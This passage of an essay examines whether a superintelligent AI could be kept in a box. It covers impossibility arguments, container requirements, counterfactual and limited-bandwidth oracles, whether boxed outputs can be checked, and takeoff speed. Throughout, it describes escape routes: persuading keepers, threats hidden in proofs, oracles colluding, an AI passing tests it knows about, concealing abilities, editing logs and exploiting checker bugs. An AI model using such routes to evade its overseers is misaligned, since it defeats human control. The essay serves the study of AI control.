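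CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. An AI could outperform people at everything they do without running them, and its designers could build it not to. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argue that formal verification, which means proving that software behaves as specified, works only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine restricted in this way couldn't help with problems such as epidemics or climate change. The halting problem doesn't settle this claim, because it is about engineering.

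Another reason the theorem doesn't rule out a box is that Alfonseca and colleagues use "containment" to mean a perfect filter, which blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one. A sealed room blocks both, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. Step 4 of the proof even assumes that a program cut off from the world harms nobody. The result therefore bears mainly on the decision to release an AI, or to let a particular output through, and much less on whether the box will hold in the meantime.

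Alfonseca and colleagues made their claim more cautious between the first draft in 2016 and publication in 2021. In the draft, they wrote that "such containment" is impossible in principle. In the published version, they changed this to "total containment" and added that approximate methods could at best achieve "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Most safety engineering accepts some error rate. The tolerable rate depends on how bad a mistake would be, and a mistake with a superintelligence could be permanent.

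Alfonseca and colleagues' second conclusion is that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because there is also no procedure that can decide, for every program, whether it displays superintelligence. This would threaten the recognition condition, but the same reply applies. A laboratory needs only good evidence about the model it has just trained, not a test that works for all possible programs.

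*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the argument from Rice's theorem to alignment. If the theorem ruled out boxing, it would also rule out alignment, the main alternative, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

A real AI would still be hard to check. The proof assumes that the harmful operation is clearly labelled, but nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers everything an AI might do in the world. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unforeseen consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. The people keeping an AI in a box would have to judge it from tests and partial proofs, and they could be wrong.

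### Leaks and what a container is for

The third argument comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who considered creating advanced AI inside a simulated world, where it could act freely without being able to affect the real one. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful or interesting only if it has some effect on people, who must at least be able to observe it. Once they do, information has left the simulation and begun to influence them.

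Chalmers thought that a box would have to keep information from getting in as well as out. An AI that had read human texts could learn a lot about human psychology and use it to make its observers want to release it, even without talking to them. Withholding all texts would not be enough, because people design the simulated world and the AI might learn about them from its quirks. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

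Observation isn't in itself a leak under the definition of a box used here, because the keepers have chosen that channel, but Chalmers's argument shows that choosing a channel doesn't make it safe. He still recommended starting in a simulation. With AI at or somewhat above human level, he thought it reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people could study the system without giving it any control over the world. They could also slow the simulation down if they didn't like what they saw. Slowing it down partly answers Vinge's picture of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its guards, since the guards control the computer's clock. But the guards lose time while their rivals' machines run at full speed.

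Babcock and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They agree that containment is "not a long-term solution" and defend it only as a tool for the testing period. For that purpose, the box has to hold against the AI being tested, which may be far less capable than the superintelligence that Chalmers thought would get out.

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues set out six requirements for a container of this kind:

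- It has no input or output channels that the developers don't know about.
- The AI can't alter the logs and debugging information that people use to study it.
- Automatic checks can shut the AI down, and it can neither remove them nor inspect them in detail.
- Developers can repeat a run with the same inputs and get the same result.
- After a test, they can restore the hardware to a clean state.
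- Experiments that run at the same time or on the same machines can't communicate with each other.

Several of these requirements protect the evidence rather than the public. If an AI could edit its own logs, its keepers couldn't trust their test results. A container that met all six requirements would give them an accurate record of what the AI did, but it couldn't guarantee that the AI would behave the same way after its release. Babcock and colleagues expect that an AGI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. They also point out that testing whether it is safe to test an AGI may itself be unsafe.

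In 2016 they knew of no software that met all six requirements. A year later they reported that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing or virtualization product they had looked at. (A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, and virtualization runs one operating system inside another.) They thought it was probably feasible to fix every flaw that a person could easily find, but saw no reason to think that any of these products would withstand something smarter than a person. In 2026 some sandboxes failed to contain models under test, which supports their concern.

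Babcock and colleagues propose several barriers, one outside another, with alarms in the outer ones. If each of three barriers had a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail only once in a thousand attempts. A clever AI makes independence hard to achieve, because whatever lets it past one barrier may help with the next, so they want the barriers to work in dissimilar ways. The alarms may matter even more, because they give the keepers a chance to shut the system down when it has passed only the first barrier. But developers who have seen many false alarms might start to ignore the alarms or turn them off.

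The burden of using a box may be a bigger obstacle than designing one. Babcock and colleagues call containment light if it is about as much trouble as adopting a new software library, medium if it noticeably slows the work, and heavy if it severely limits the AI's performance or usefulness. Light containment suits groups that don't have AGI yet and only need to contain a system until they notice a breakthrough. It probably wouldn't hold a superintelligence, which they think calls for heavy containment. But they expect that anyone who used heavy containment in a competitive race would fall behind. If so, the first developer to build a superintelligence would probably not be using a box that might hold it.

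## What a boxed AI could be used for

Even if heavy containment works, the laboratory still has to get something out of the AI that justifies the burden. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, that a laboratory can't do this safely. In their view, a computer buried in concrete is safe but can't cure cancer, and any output that could help to cure it also gives the AI a way to affect the world.

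Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Her colleagues hope that she will bring back technology no human could have invented. To build it, she would almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI would be acting through her. This would be true even if nobody could talk Alice into opening the box, because she follows the AI's instructions to get the invention her colleagues want. People often misread the argument as being about persuasion.

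The example assumes that people can't check the AI's useful answers. If Alice could check each instruction and all its consequences, she could refuse the harmful ones. Yudkowsky defends the assumption in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argues that a powerful AI considers options that people don't, and that its outputs take effect through a world nobody fully understands. A plan is worth asking for only if it draws on something people don't know, so they can't predict all its results from what they do know. He concludes that people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world.

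The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in practically every field of research and development, verifying an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

Checking an answer can mean finding out whether it does what the keepers asked for, or whether it also does something else. Christiano's evidence is stronger for the first kind of check, because most engineers who submit a design aren't trying to sneak a second function past the reviewer, but an AI with bad goals might. How hard either check is depends a lot on the kind of answer.

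### A proof, a drug and a business plan

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and came with no paper, according to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved the hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. They had also run several independent proof checkers, so nobody had to follow the reasoning to confirm the proof. One checker accepted the whole proof in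 under half an hour, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Keepers could use the same procedure on a boxed AI, although Claude was not in a box. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source could not have reached them, but they could still have had flaws. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of doing the work. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless somebody had asked it to. He built one of the checkers that the volunteers used, which comes with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false proof.

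So an AI can find an answer that people had failed to find for 167 years, and people can confirm within a day that it is right. But in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Christiano warned that a valid proof might also encode a threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more influence. A proof of seventeen million lines has plenty of room for such a threat. To guard against this, keepers could have the checker report only "valid" or "invalid" and then destroy the proof. They would know that the theorem was true but learn none of the ideas behind it. *Relevant limited AI* describes an oracle of this kind and objects that nobody has a plan for saving the world that needs only a list of provable theorems.

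Christiano looked for a way to recover the proof itself without letting the AI choose it. The keepers would ask a series of AIs whether there is a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on. Once they knew the shortest length, they would build up a proof of that length digit by digit, asking whether one begins with 0, then whether one begins with 00, and so on. Each AI would deliver its attempt to an automatic filter, which would tell the keepers only whether it had succeeded. The result would be the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so no AI would have picked it. He estimated that about 80 cleverer questions would be enough for a proof a trillion symbols long. But commenters objected that the AIs might cooperate by predicting one another's behaviour, even without exchanging messages. One could then pretend to fail, and accept its punishment, to help a later one escape. Christiano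 added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

A drug is harder to check than a proof. If the keepers ask for a treatment for pancreatic cancer, no program can tell them whether the molecule works, so they have to test it on cells, animals and eventually patients. Trials are good at showing whether tumours shrink and they catch many side effects, but only those that appear during the trial and in the organs doctors monitor. An AI that knew far more biology than the doctors could choose a molecule that does its damage ten years later. It would probably have several molecules to choose from, and *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* points out that an AI can influence people by choosing which of several correct solutions to give them. The keepers would be much safer if they asked only about compounds that pharmacists have dispensed for decades, but they would give up any drug nobody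 has thought of.

A boxed AI could write a business plan, but its keepers could fully test the plan only by carrying it out, and by then its effects would already have happened. Suppose the AI writes two hundred pages on how to turn a small shipping firm into the largest in the country. Accountants can check the sums and lawyers can check the contracts, but the plan's effects depend on how rivals, customers and officials respond over several years. Even a large profit wouldn't show that the advice was good, because the firm might have prospered anyway. For a similar problem with research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest funding the AI's choice alongside another project picked at random. The comparison would show which project did better on whatever the judges looked at, but not what else the AI's choice had caused.

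Yudkowsky's premise is therefore wrong about the correctness of mathematical proofs, partly right about drugs and mostly right about business plans. The keepers can respond by asking only for answers they can check. They could also try to change what the AI gains from a harmful answer, or which answers it can give.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke assume the worst case, an oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent, acts to maximize its reward and would get the most reward by escaping. They also assume that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it. An ordinary oracle would always give such an answer, even if the box had no other leak.

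Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer. Suppose the keepers ask what a company's share price will be in three months:

1. The oracle answers with a number, *o*.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. In this example, the chance of erasure is 1%.
3. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero. Only then do people read *o*.
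4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads *o*. An automatic grader waits three months, looks up the actual price, *F*, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*). Here *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning the oracle gets the highest expected score by stating its true expectation. One such rule is the negative squared error, *S* = −(*F* − *o*)². With this rule, the oracle's best answer is the average price it expects if nobody reads its prediction.

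Suppose that in that world the price is equally likely to be 90 or 110. An answer of 100 will be off by 10 either way, so it scores −100 if there is an erasure, and its average reward over all cases is 0.01 × −100 = −1. Now suppose that an answer of 120 would persuade readers to release the oracle. That answer will be off by 30 or 10, so its average score is −500 if there is an erasure, and its average reward is −5. The oracle gains nothing from the release, because people can read the answer only in cases where the reward is zero. With a 0.1% chance of erasure, the average rewards would be −0.1 and −0.5, so 100 would still be the better answer.

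The chance of erasure affects how useful the oracle is. At 1%, the keepers lose one answer in a hundred on average, and have a 63% chance of losing at least one of their first hundred. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so at that rate it would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 graded examples.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. When people did see it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit, because investors and customers reacted to it. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. It would correctly predict a profit of 6 for a company that would make 6 if left alone, but publishing the prediction would raise the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy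 of its published predictions could have predicted 10.5 and made that come true, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this effect performativity and counts it among the basic problems with oracle predictions.

An answer that predicts what would happen if nobody read it is most useful as a warning. If people ask about a coming epidemic, they want to know what will happen if they do nothing, so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and offers a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so its keepers don't have to lose any real ones.

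The counterfactual oracle can't usefully answer a question that the grader can't mark. If the keepers ask whether a new treatment works, they must test it whenever the answer is erased, or the oracle has no reason to get the answer right. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

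The design also assumes that the AI can't manipulate the grader, and that it cares only about its reward for the current question. The second assumption is a large one, because developers choose the reward but training may not produce an AI that wants only that. A participant in Armstrong's 2019 competition for good oracle questions, announced in *Contest*, conceded that their own entry failed for this reason. The design therefore requires alignment to succeed in part. The AI must want only a good score on the current question, though it doesn't have to share human values.

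The competition offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that were safe and useful. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best ideas for using the counterfactual oracle were to ask it what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. One entry asked for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum over some future period if nobody saw the oracle's answer. Readers would get the research early, and it would resemble what people would have written anyway.

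Another participant pointed out that if a hostile AI arose elsewhere during that period, an accurate prediction might include messages written by that AI to manipulate the people reading the prediction. The oracle would deliver these messages even when working as intended. A shorter prediction period reduces the risk but also limits how far ahead of human researchers the answers can be.

### Choosing from a list

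Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded in the usual way, after people read its answer and see what happens. But it can only choose from a list of answers that its keepers wrote and judged safe. It may still have an incentive to escape, but the list contains no answer that would free it.

In their example, the oracle has to name the company on a list *L* whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward is *R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1), where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the chosen company's rank, with 1 being the best. With 1,000 companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the top company, 0 for the bottom one, and 899/999, or about 0.9, for the one ranked 101st.

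An oracle that chooses from 1,000 answers can send at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. That is as much as ten yes-or-no answers, or slightly more than two letters of the alphabet, which is too little to argue for its release. The timing of the answer has to be fixed too, because an oracle that could choose which second of a minute to answer in could send almost 6 more bits. Christiano's 2010 scheme prevented this by having the filter always report after exactly ten minutes.

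The limit applies to each answer, so ten questions allow about 100 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the oracle to maximize only its next reward, because it might otherwise spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Using several oracles doesn't solve the problem. Suppose only messages of up to 5 bits are known to be safe, and the keepers have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask a different oracle for each half of the answer. But if they can't check the first half until they have the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

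A short answer can also have large consequences. If one of the 1,000 options is a disastrous policy that looks sensible, the AI needs only 10 bits to recommend it. The design's safety is therefore limited by how well the keepers can judge the worst option on their list.

Announcing an answer to a question also must not change which answer is best. Questions about share prices can fail this test, since investors who hear the oracle's choice may buy the shares and push up the price. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

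This oracle also can't invent anything. It could only choose the most promising of, say, 1,000 known compounds or shipping plans. If Alice took its advice, she would only carry out plans her colleagues had already examined. She would be much safer, but she would not bring back technology that no human could have invented.

### Studying, extracting and holding

How much the dilemma matters depends on the keepers' purpose, which might be to study a system before releasing it, get a few valuable answers from it, or hold it indefinitely.

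Keepers who want to study the AI need evidence about it rather than its inventions, so they can watch it work on problems and throw away the solutions. Nobody has to take Alice's role. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of a talk by Chalmers, adds that observers should be able to see what a simulated AI does without letting it see how they react. The keepers act only on their own verdict about the AI, but an AI that wants to go free still has a reason to mislead them.

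A box used for study has to last as long as the tests, perhaps a few weeks or months for each system. It is no longer needed once the keepers have enough evidence to release the AI or decide to delete it. Deleting it deals with that one system, but its makers still have to build and test a better one. As Yudkowsky notes, knowing that a system is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't.

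If the keepers want answers, the box has to last until they have them and have shut the AI down. In 2010, Christiano thought this would probably not take long, because an AI that good at solving problems could quickly help people reach a more stable situation. (He didn't think boxing was a good idea, only that it was worth thinking about in case people had no better option.) The oracle designs can take longer. A counterfactual oracle usually shuts down at once, but after an erasure the episode lasts until the grader knows the result, which takes three months in the share price example. If a low-bandwidth oracle picks research projects and the keepers judge them after a year, ten questions asked one after another take ten years, and a rival could easily catch up in that time.

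A boxed AI's answers can end the need for a box only if they help people build an AI that doesn't need one, or protect them from other people's AIs. *Relevant limited AI* finds no such use for a list of provable theorems. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* is more hopeful. It proposes giving a boxed AI mathematically specified problems and questioning it through interactive proofs. In these proofs, a weak checker can catch a powerful prover's false claims by asking unpredictable questions. In principle, this method works for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, a much larger class than those whose solutions are easy to check directly. But someone would still have to state the problem of making the world safe in mathematical terms.

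Christiano's later view makes the condition easier to meet. He doesn't think any single answer has to save the world, since AI can reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research and by demonstrating the risks convincingly. He also expects AI to be useful for this before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. If he is right, keepers could get many modest answers from systems that are much easier to contain than a superintelligence. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* suggests starting with the parts of alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. The speaker is most optimistic about these parts and hopes they will then help to automate the conceptual parts, which are harder to judge.

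Holding an AI indefinitely requires a box that never fails. Even if the chance of failure were only 1% a year, an escape would be more likely than not within 69 years. The keepers would have little reason to take that risk with an AI that told them nothing, since they could delete it instead. If it keeps answering questions, each answer is another chance to do harm, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people may come to depend on it. Switching it off might then be very disruptive, even if the box had never failed. This situation would continue until somebody outside the box solved alignment or the keepers gave up the answers and deleted the AI.

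## Does AGI arrive at a single moment?

In each use of a box described so far, the makers enclosed the AI before it could do any harm outside. This is easiest to arrange if AGI arrives at a single moment, roughly as Yudkowsky has long expected. Christiano, Hanson and Drexler doubt that it will, for different reasons.

### Is nearly finished AI nearly as good?

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano argued that if many people are trying to build something, and a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful, somebody will usually build the worse version first. He therefore expected that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one that is already changing the world almost as fast. He predicted that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It currently doubles about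 every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their online debate, Yudkowsky responds to the essay. He agrees that there will be precursors, but he doesn't think that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. For example, an engine that is complete except for its pistons doesn't run at all. His own examples include the first nuclear reactor, which was almost able to start a chain reaction an hour before it did, but was still useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He expects the economy to grow at about its usual rate until the world abruptly ends.

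Yudkowsky thinks Christiano conflates a system's technology, its abilities, and their consequences, which can advance at different rates. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights might have far less than 95% of the ability of one built on all 20. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added few new techniques to existing ones but still improved on earlier programs by more than the trend predicted. A small gain in ability can also change how an AI behaves. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would wait, while one that could hide everything might act against them. Some gains have little effect until another obstacle is removed. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour rather than a day saves little time if approval takes months.

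Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a sudden jump in ability is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as people but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap overnight, but only because it had overlooked something obvious. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they are less likely to miss such an improvement. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still got from something like a chimpanzee to a mind capable of nuclear engineering by adding a fairly small number of genes, so steps of that kind exist and AI researchers might take one.

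Yudkowsky is right that such steps exist, but the example gives little evidence of how often developers who are already looking for every gain will come across one. The history of real steam engines supports Christiano's view. The earliest were weak, wasteful pumps, but they were still worth building, and it took more than a century to get from them to a locomotive. Christiano nevertheless told Astral Codex Ten that he still saw about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff.

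### One product or many

Hanson doubts that AGI will be a single product invented at a particular time and place. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. The world industrialised over decades, with no one day when it happened. If AGI arrives in a similar way, there may be no one laboratory that has it. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks less likely because machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading, but his doubt about a single product doesn't depend on that forecast.

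Drexler, the advocate of confinement whom Vinge criticised in 1993, proposed in 2019 that advanced AI could take the form of many specialised services. One might translate, another design circuits, and others help develop new services. Together they could do everything people can, although no single system would have all those abilities or pursue long-term goals of its own. A company could still isolate a risky service, but it would have no AGI to contain.

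The best reply is that with a general system, people don't have to build a separate service for each job. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to do industrial design can just learn how. He expects a single AGI design to learn new fields the same way, without people or other AIs having to adapt it to each one. If he is right, it would probably displace a collection of narrower services.

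Experience up to December 2026 supports Hanson's view more than Drexler's. The leading language models are general. Claude models, for example, have both proved the Riemann hypothesis and broken into software. But several companies have such models, and each keeps replacing its own, so it would be hard to single out one as the invention of AGI.

### A new method from a small team

Byrnes accepts that language models have improved smoothly, but he expects superintelligence to come from a different method. He thinks human intelligence rests on a fairly simple but powerful way of learning that nobody has worked out yet. He points out that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure, and that the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a small genome. People went on to invent farming, science and rockets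 with that same brain design.

Byrnes guesses that once brain-like AI does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about language models, the same transition takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects it to take two calendar years at most, and he wouldn't rule out it happening within a week, in a single training run. He also thinks that training a human-level system from scratch might need only one gaming graphics card.

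Byrnes argues that no useful, slightly worse version of brain-like AI would come first. In his view, language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas brain-like AI would have to learn from nothing, like AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes little more. Brain-like AI would also attract few customers or investors until it could do something that language models couldn't, and Byrnes thinks it would be almost finished by then.

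Critics reply that an early version would probably waste computing power but could still be valuable. Developers could run it in the data centres they have built for language models, perhaps years before it would fit on a gaming card. They could also combine parts of it with language models. Byrnes challenges his opponents to name a bottleneck that would keep promising brain-like AI short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. They point to inefficiency, because the first versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and reducing that could take years.

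Both sides can draw on evolution. It proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, which suggests that partial versions of the human brain were useful too. But a person who copies a finished steam engine one part at a time may see nothing move until the last part is in place. The critics' point about data centres seems stronger, because a developer with a weak but promising method has good reason to try it on a large computer. Nobody can settle the question by experiment until someone finds a method for building AGI.

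In Byrnes's scenario, AGI would arrive at a single moment, but there might soon be more than one place where it would need to be boxed. He expects that tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. The first team's lead would depend on keeping the method secret, and he thinks deliberately going slowly would lengthen the takeoff by months at best.

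### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that progress would jump around the arrival of AGI. Its researchers found none of them convincing, though they consider the question open. One argument, which resembles Byrnes's, is that if intelligence rests on a single simple algorithm, finding it could bring a huge gain at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, but jumps have been rare. The argument would become compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and very simple inventions tended to cause jumps.

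A developer with one AGI could soon run a million copies, which is another argument that AGI would arrive at a single moment. Copying can make an existing jump in capability bigger, but it is hard to see how it could start one, since any software can be copied and the copies usually replace something only slightly worse.

The argument from thresholds is closer to Yudkowsky's. AI Impacts replies to it with a hypothetical case in which guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so a jump in speed might not bring a big jump in value for money. AI Impacts admits that this reply is theoretical. The reply also applies only to abilities that somebody is paying for. No customer is paying developers to build an AI that can deceive its keepers, so competition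 gives no reason to expect that ability to grow smoothly.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends in subjects from bridges to superconductors to find out how common jumps are. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and counted a jump as robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough.

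| What the survey counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with a robust jump of at least 100 years | 12 |
| Events that caused a jump of at least 10 years | 63 |
| Events that caused a robust jump of at least 100 years | 10 |

The researchers picked trends that they thought might contain jumps, so these numbers are at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Robust jumps of at least a century's worth of progress accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of even ten years' worth. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other was image recognition, which covered only 2010 to 2012.

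Nuclear weapons were among the ten big events, so Yudkowsky's example was a real one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight. Even so, the survey found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

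The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, but it could travel only hundreds of feet. Over the next 16 years, aeroplanes gained speed and range without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919, one could fly far enough, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles later broke a similar record, and Grace thinks someone following trends in rockets could have predicted it. Such a jump needn't be a surprise if people are watching the right precursor.

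Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, people containing an AI should expect further fast progress after a jump, rather than a pause in which to study the new system.

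### The record of language models

Overall progress in language models has sped up, but without a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From April 2024, the best score rose almost twice as fast as it had over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

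Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, looks more like a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Scores had followed a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

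Seven months is far less than the ten years that AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump, but measuring jumps in years makes them look small when progress is already fast. Seven months of progress in hacking ability mattered a good deal in 2026, because Mythos Preview could often develop an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, which earlier models could rarely do.

The evidence of a jump in finding flaws was much weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use. When Mythos Preview examined curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage here was probably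 that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute likewise calls the model "a step up" but adds that cyber performance was already improving rapidly. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that there was no break in the trend after allowing for the model's larger size and the time since earlier models. In thezvi's view, the real break was that developers could make models bigger again. In June, Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, which did only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests.

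### Whether progress is continuous depends on the measure

Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 20 steps, and one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in about 12% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 36% of attempts, and at 99%, in about 82%. A modest improvement on tests of single steps can therefore turn a model that usually fails at the attack into one that usually succeeds.

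AISI's results fit this pattern. It found continued improvement on separate hacking puzzles, but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The average number of steps completed probably rose less abruptly than the number of full completions, but AISI didn't publish that average.

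Older technologies had the same ambiguity. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge improvement for short messages, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the accelerating curve that better fits the warships of the period.

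Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale like degrees Celsius, where each unit always stands for the same amount. Epoch AI's general index rises in almost a straight line, while a popular graph of how long a task models can complete curves steeply upwards. Lewis thinks the two graphs show essentially the same thing with a different vertical axis. If task length measured ability directly, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better. Epoch AI's seven-month figure has the same weakness, because another reasonable way of scaling the scores could bend the trend line that Mythos Preview appeared to depart from.

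A laboratory that wants to box an AI needs to measure whether the model can do specific harmful things, such as escape its enclosure. A model could gain such an ability in a single release even while every general index of capability rose smoothly.

Progress also looks different from inside a laboratory. A developer saves many versions of a model as it trains, but the public usually gets only one. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that outside organisations received in April was much better. Some people who had seen only the early version's test results concluded that the jump was hype. Anthropic could compare the two versions and see some of the improvement between them.

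The timing of releases can also distort a chart of model rankings. Lewis imagines a laboratory that has the next top model and is the only one still making progress. If it holds the model back for months, the chart will rise by one place, as if AI had slowed down. If it releases the same improvement in a hundred small steps, the chart will show an unprecedented burst.

For boxing, what the developer sees matters most, because the developer has to act before releasing the model. But a developer that tests a model only at the end of training will see one big jump in ability, as the public does, and a model that hides its abilities could mislead both.

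### What the record leaves open

Up to December 2026, language models have developed gradually, with some steep stretches and at least one change of pace, but no single step that marks the arrival of AGI. This also counts against Yudkowsky's picture of an engine that does nothing until it is complete, since models that still lacked some human abilities were already out-arguing professional canvassers and proving famous theorems. He could still be right that a threshold lies ahead, because he never said the progress graphs would look unusual before AI reached it.

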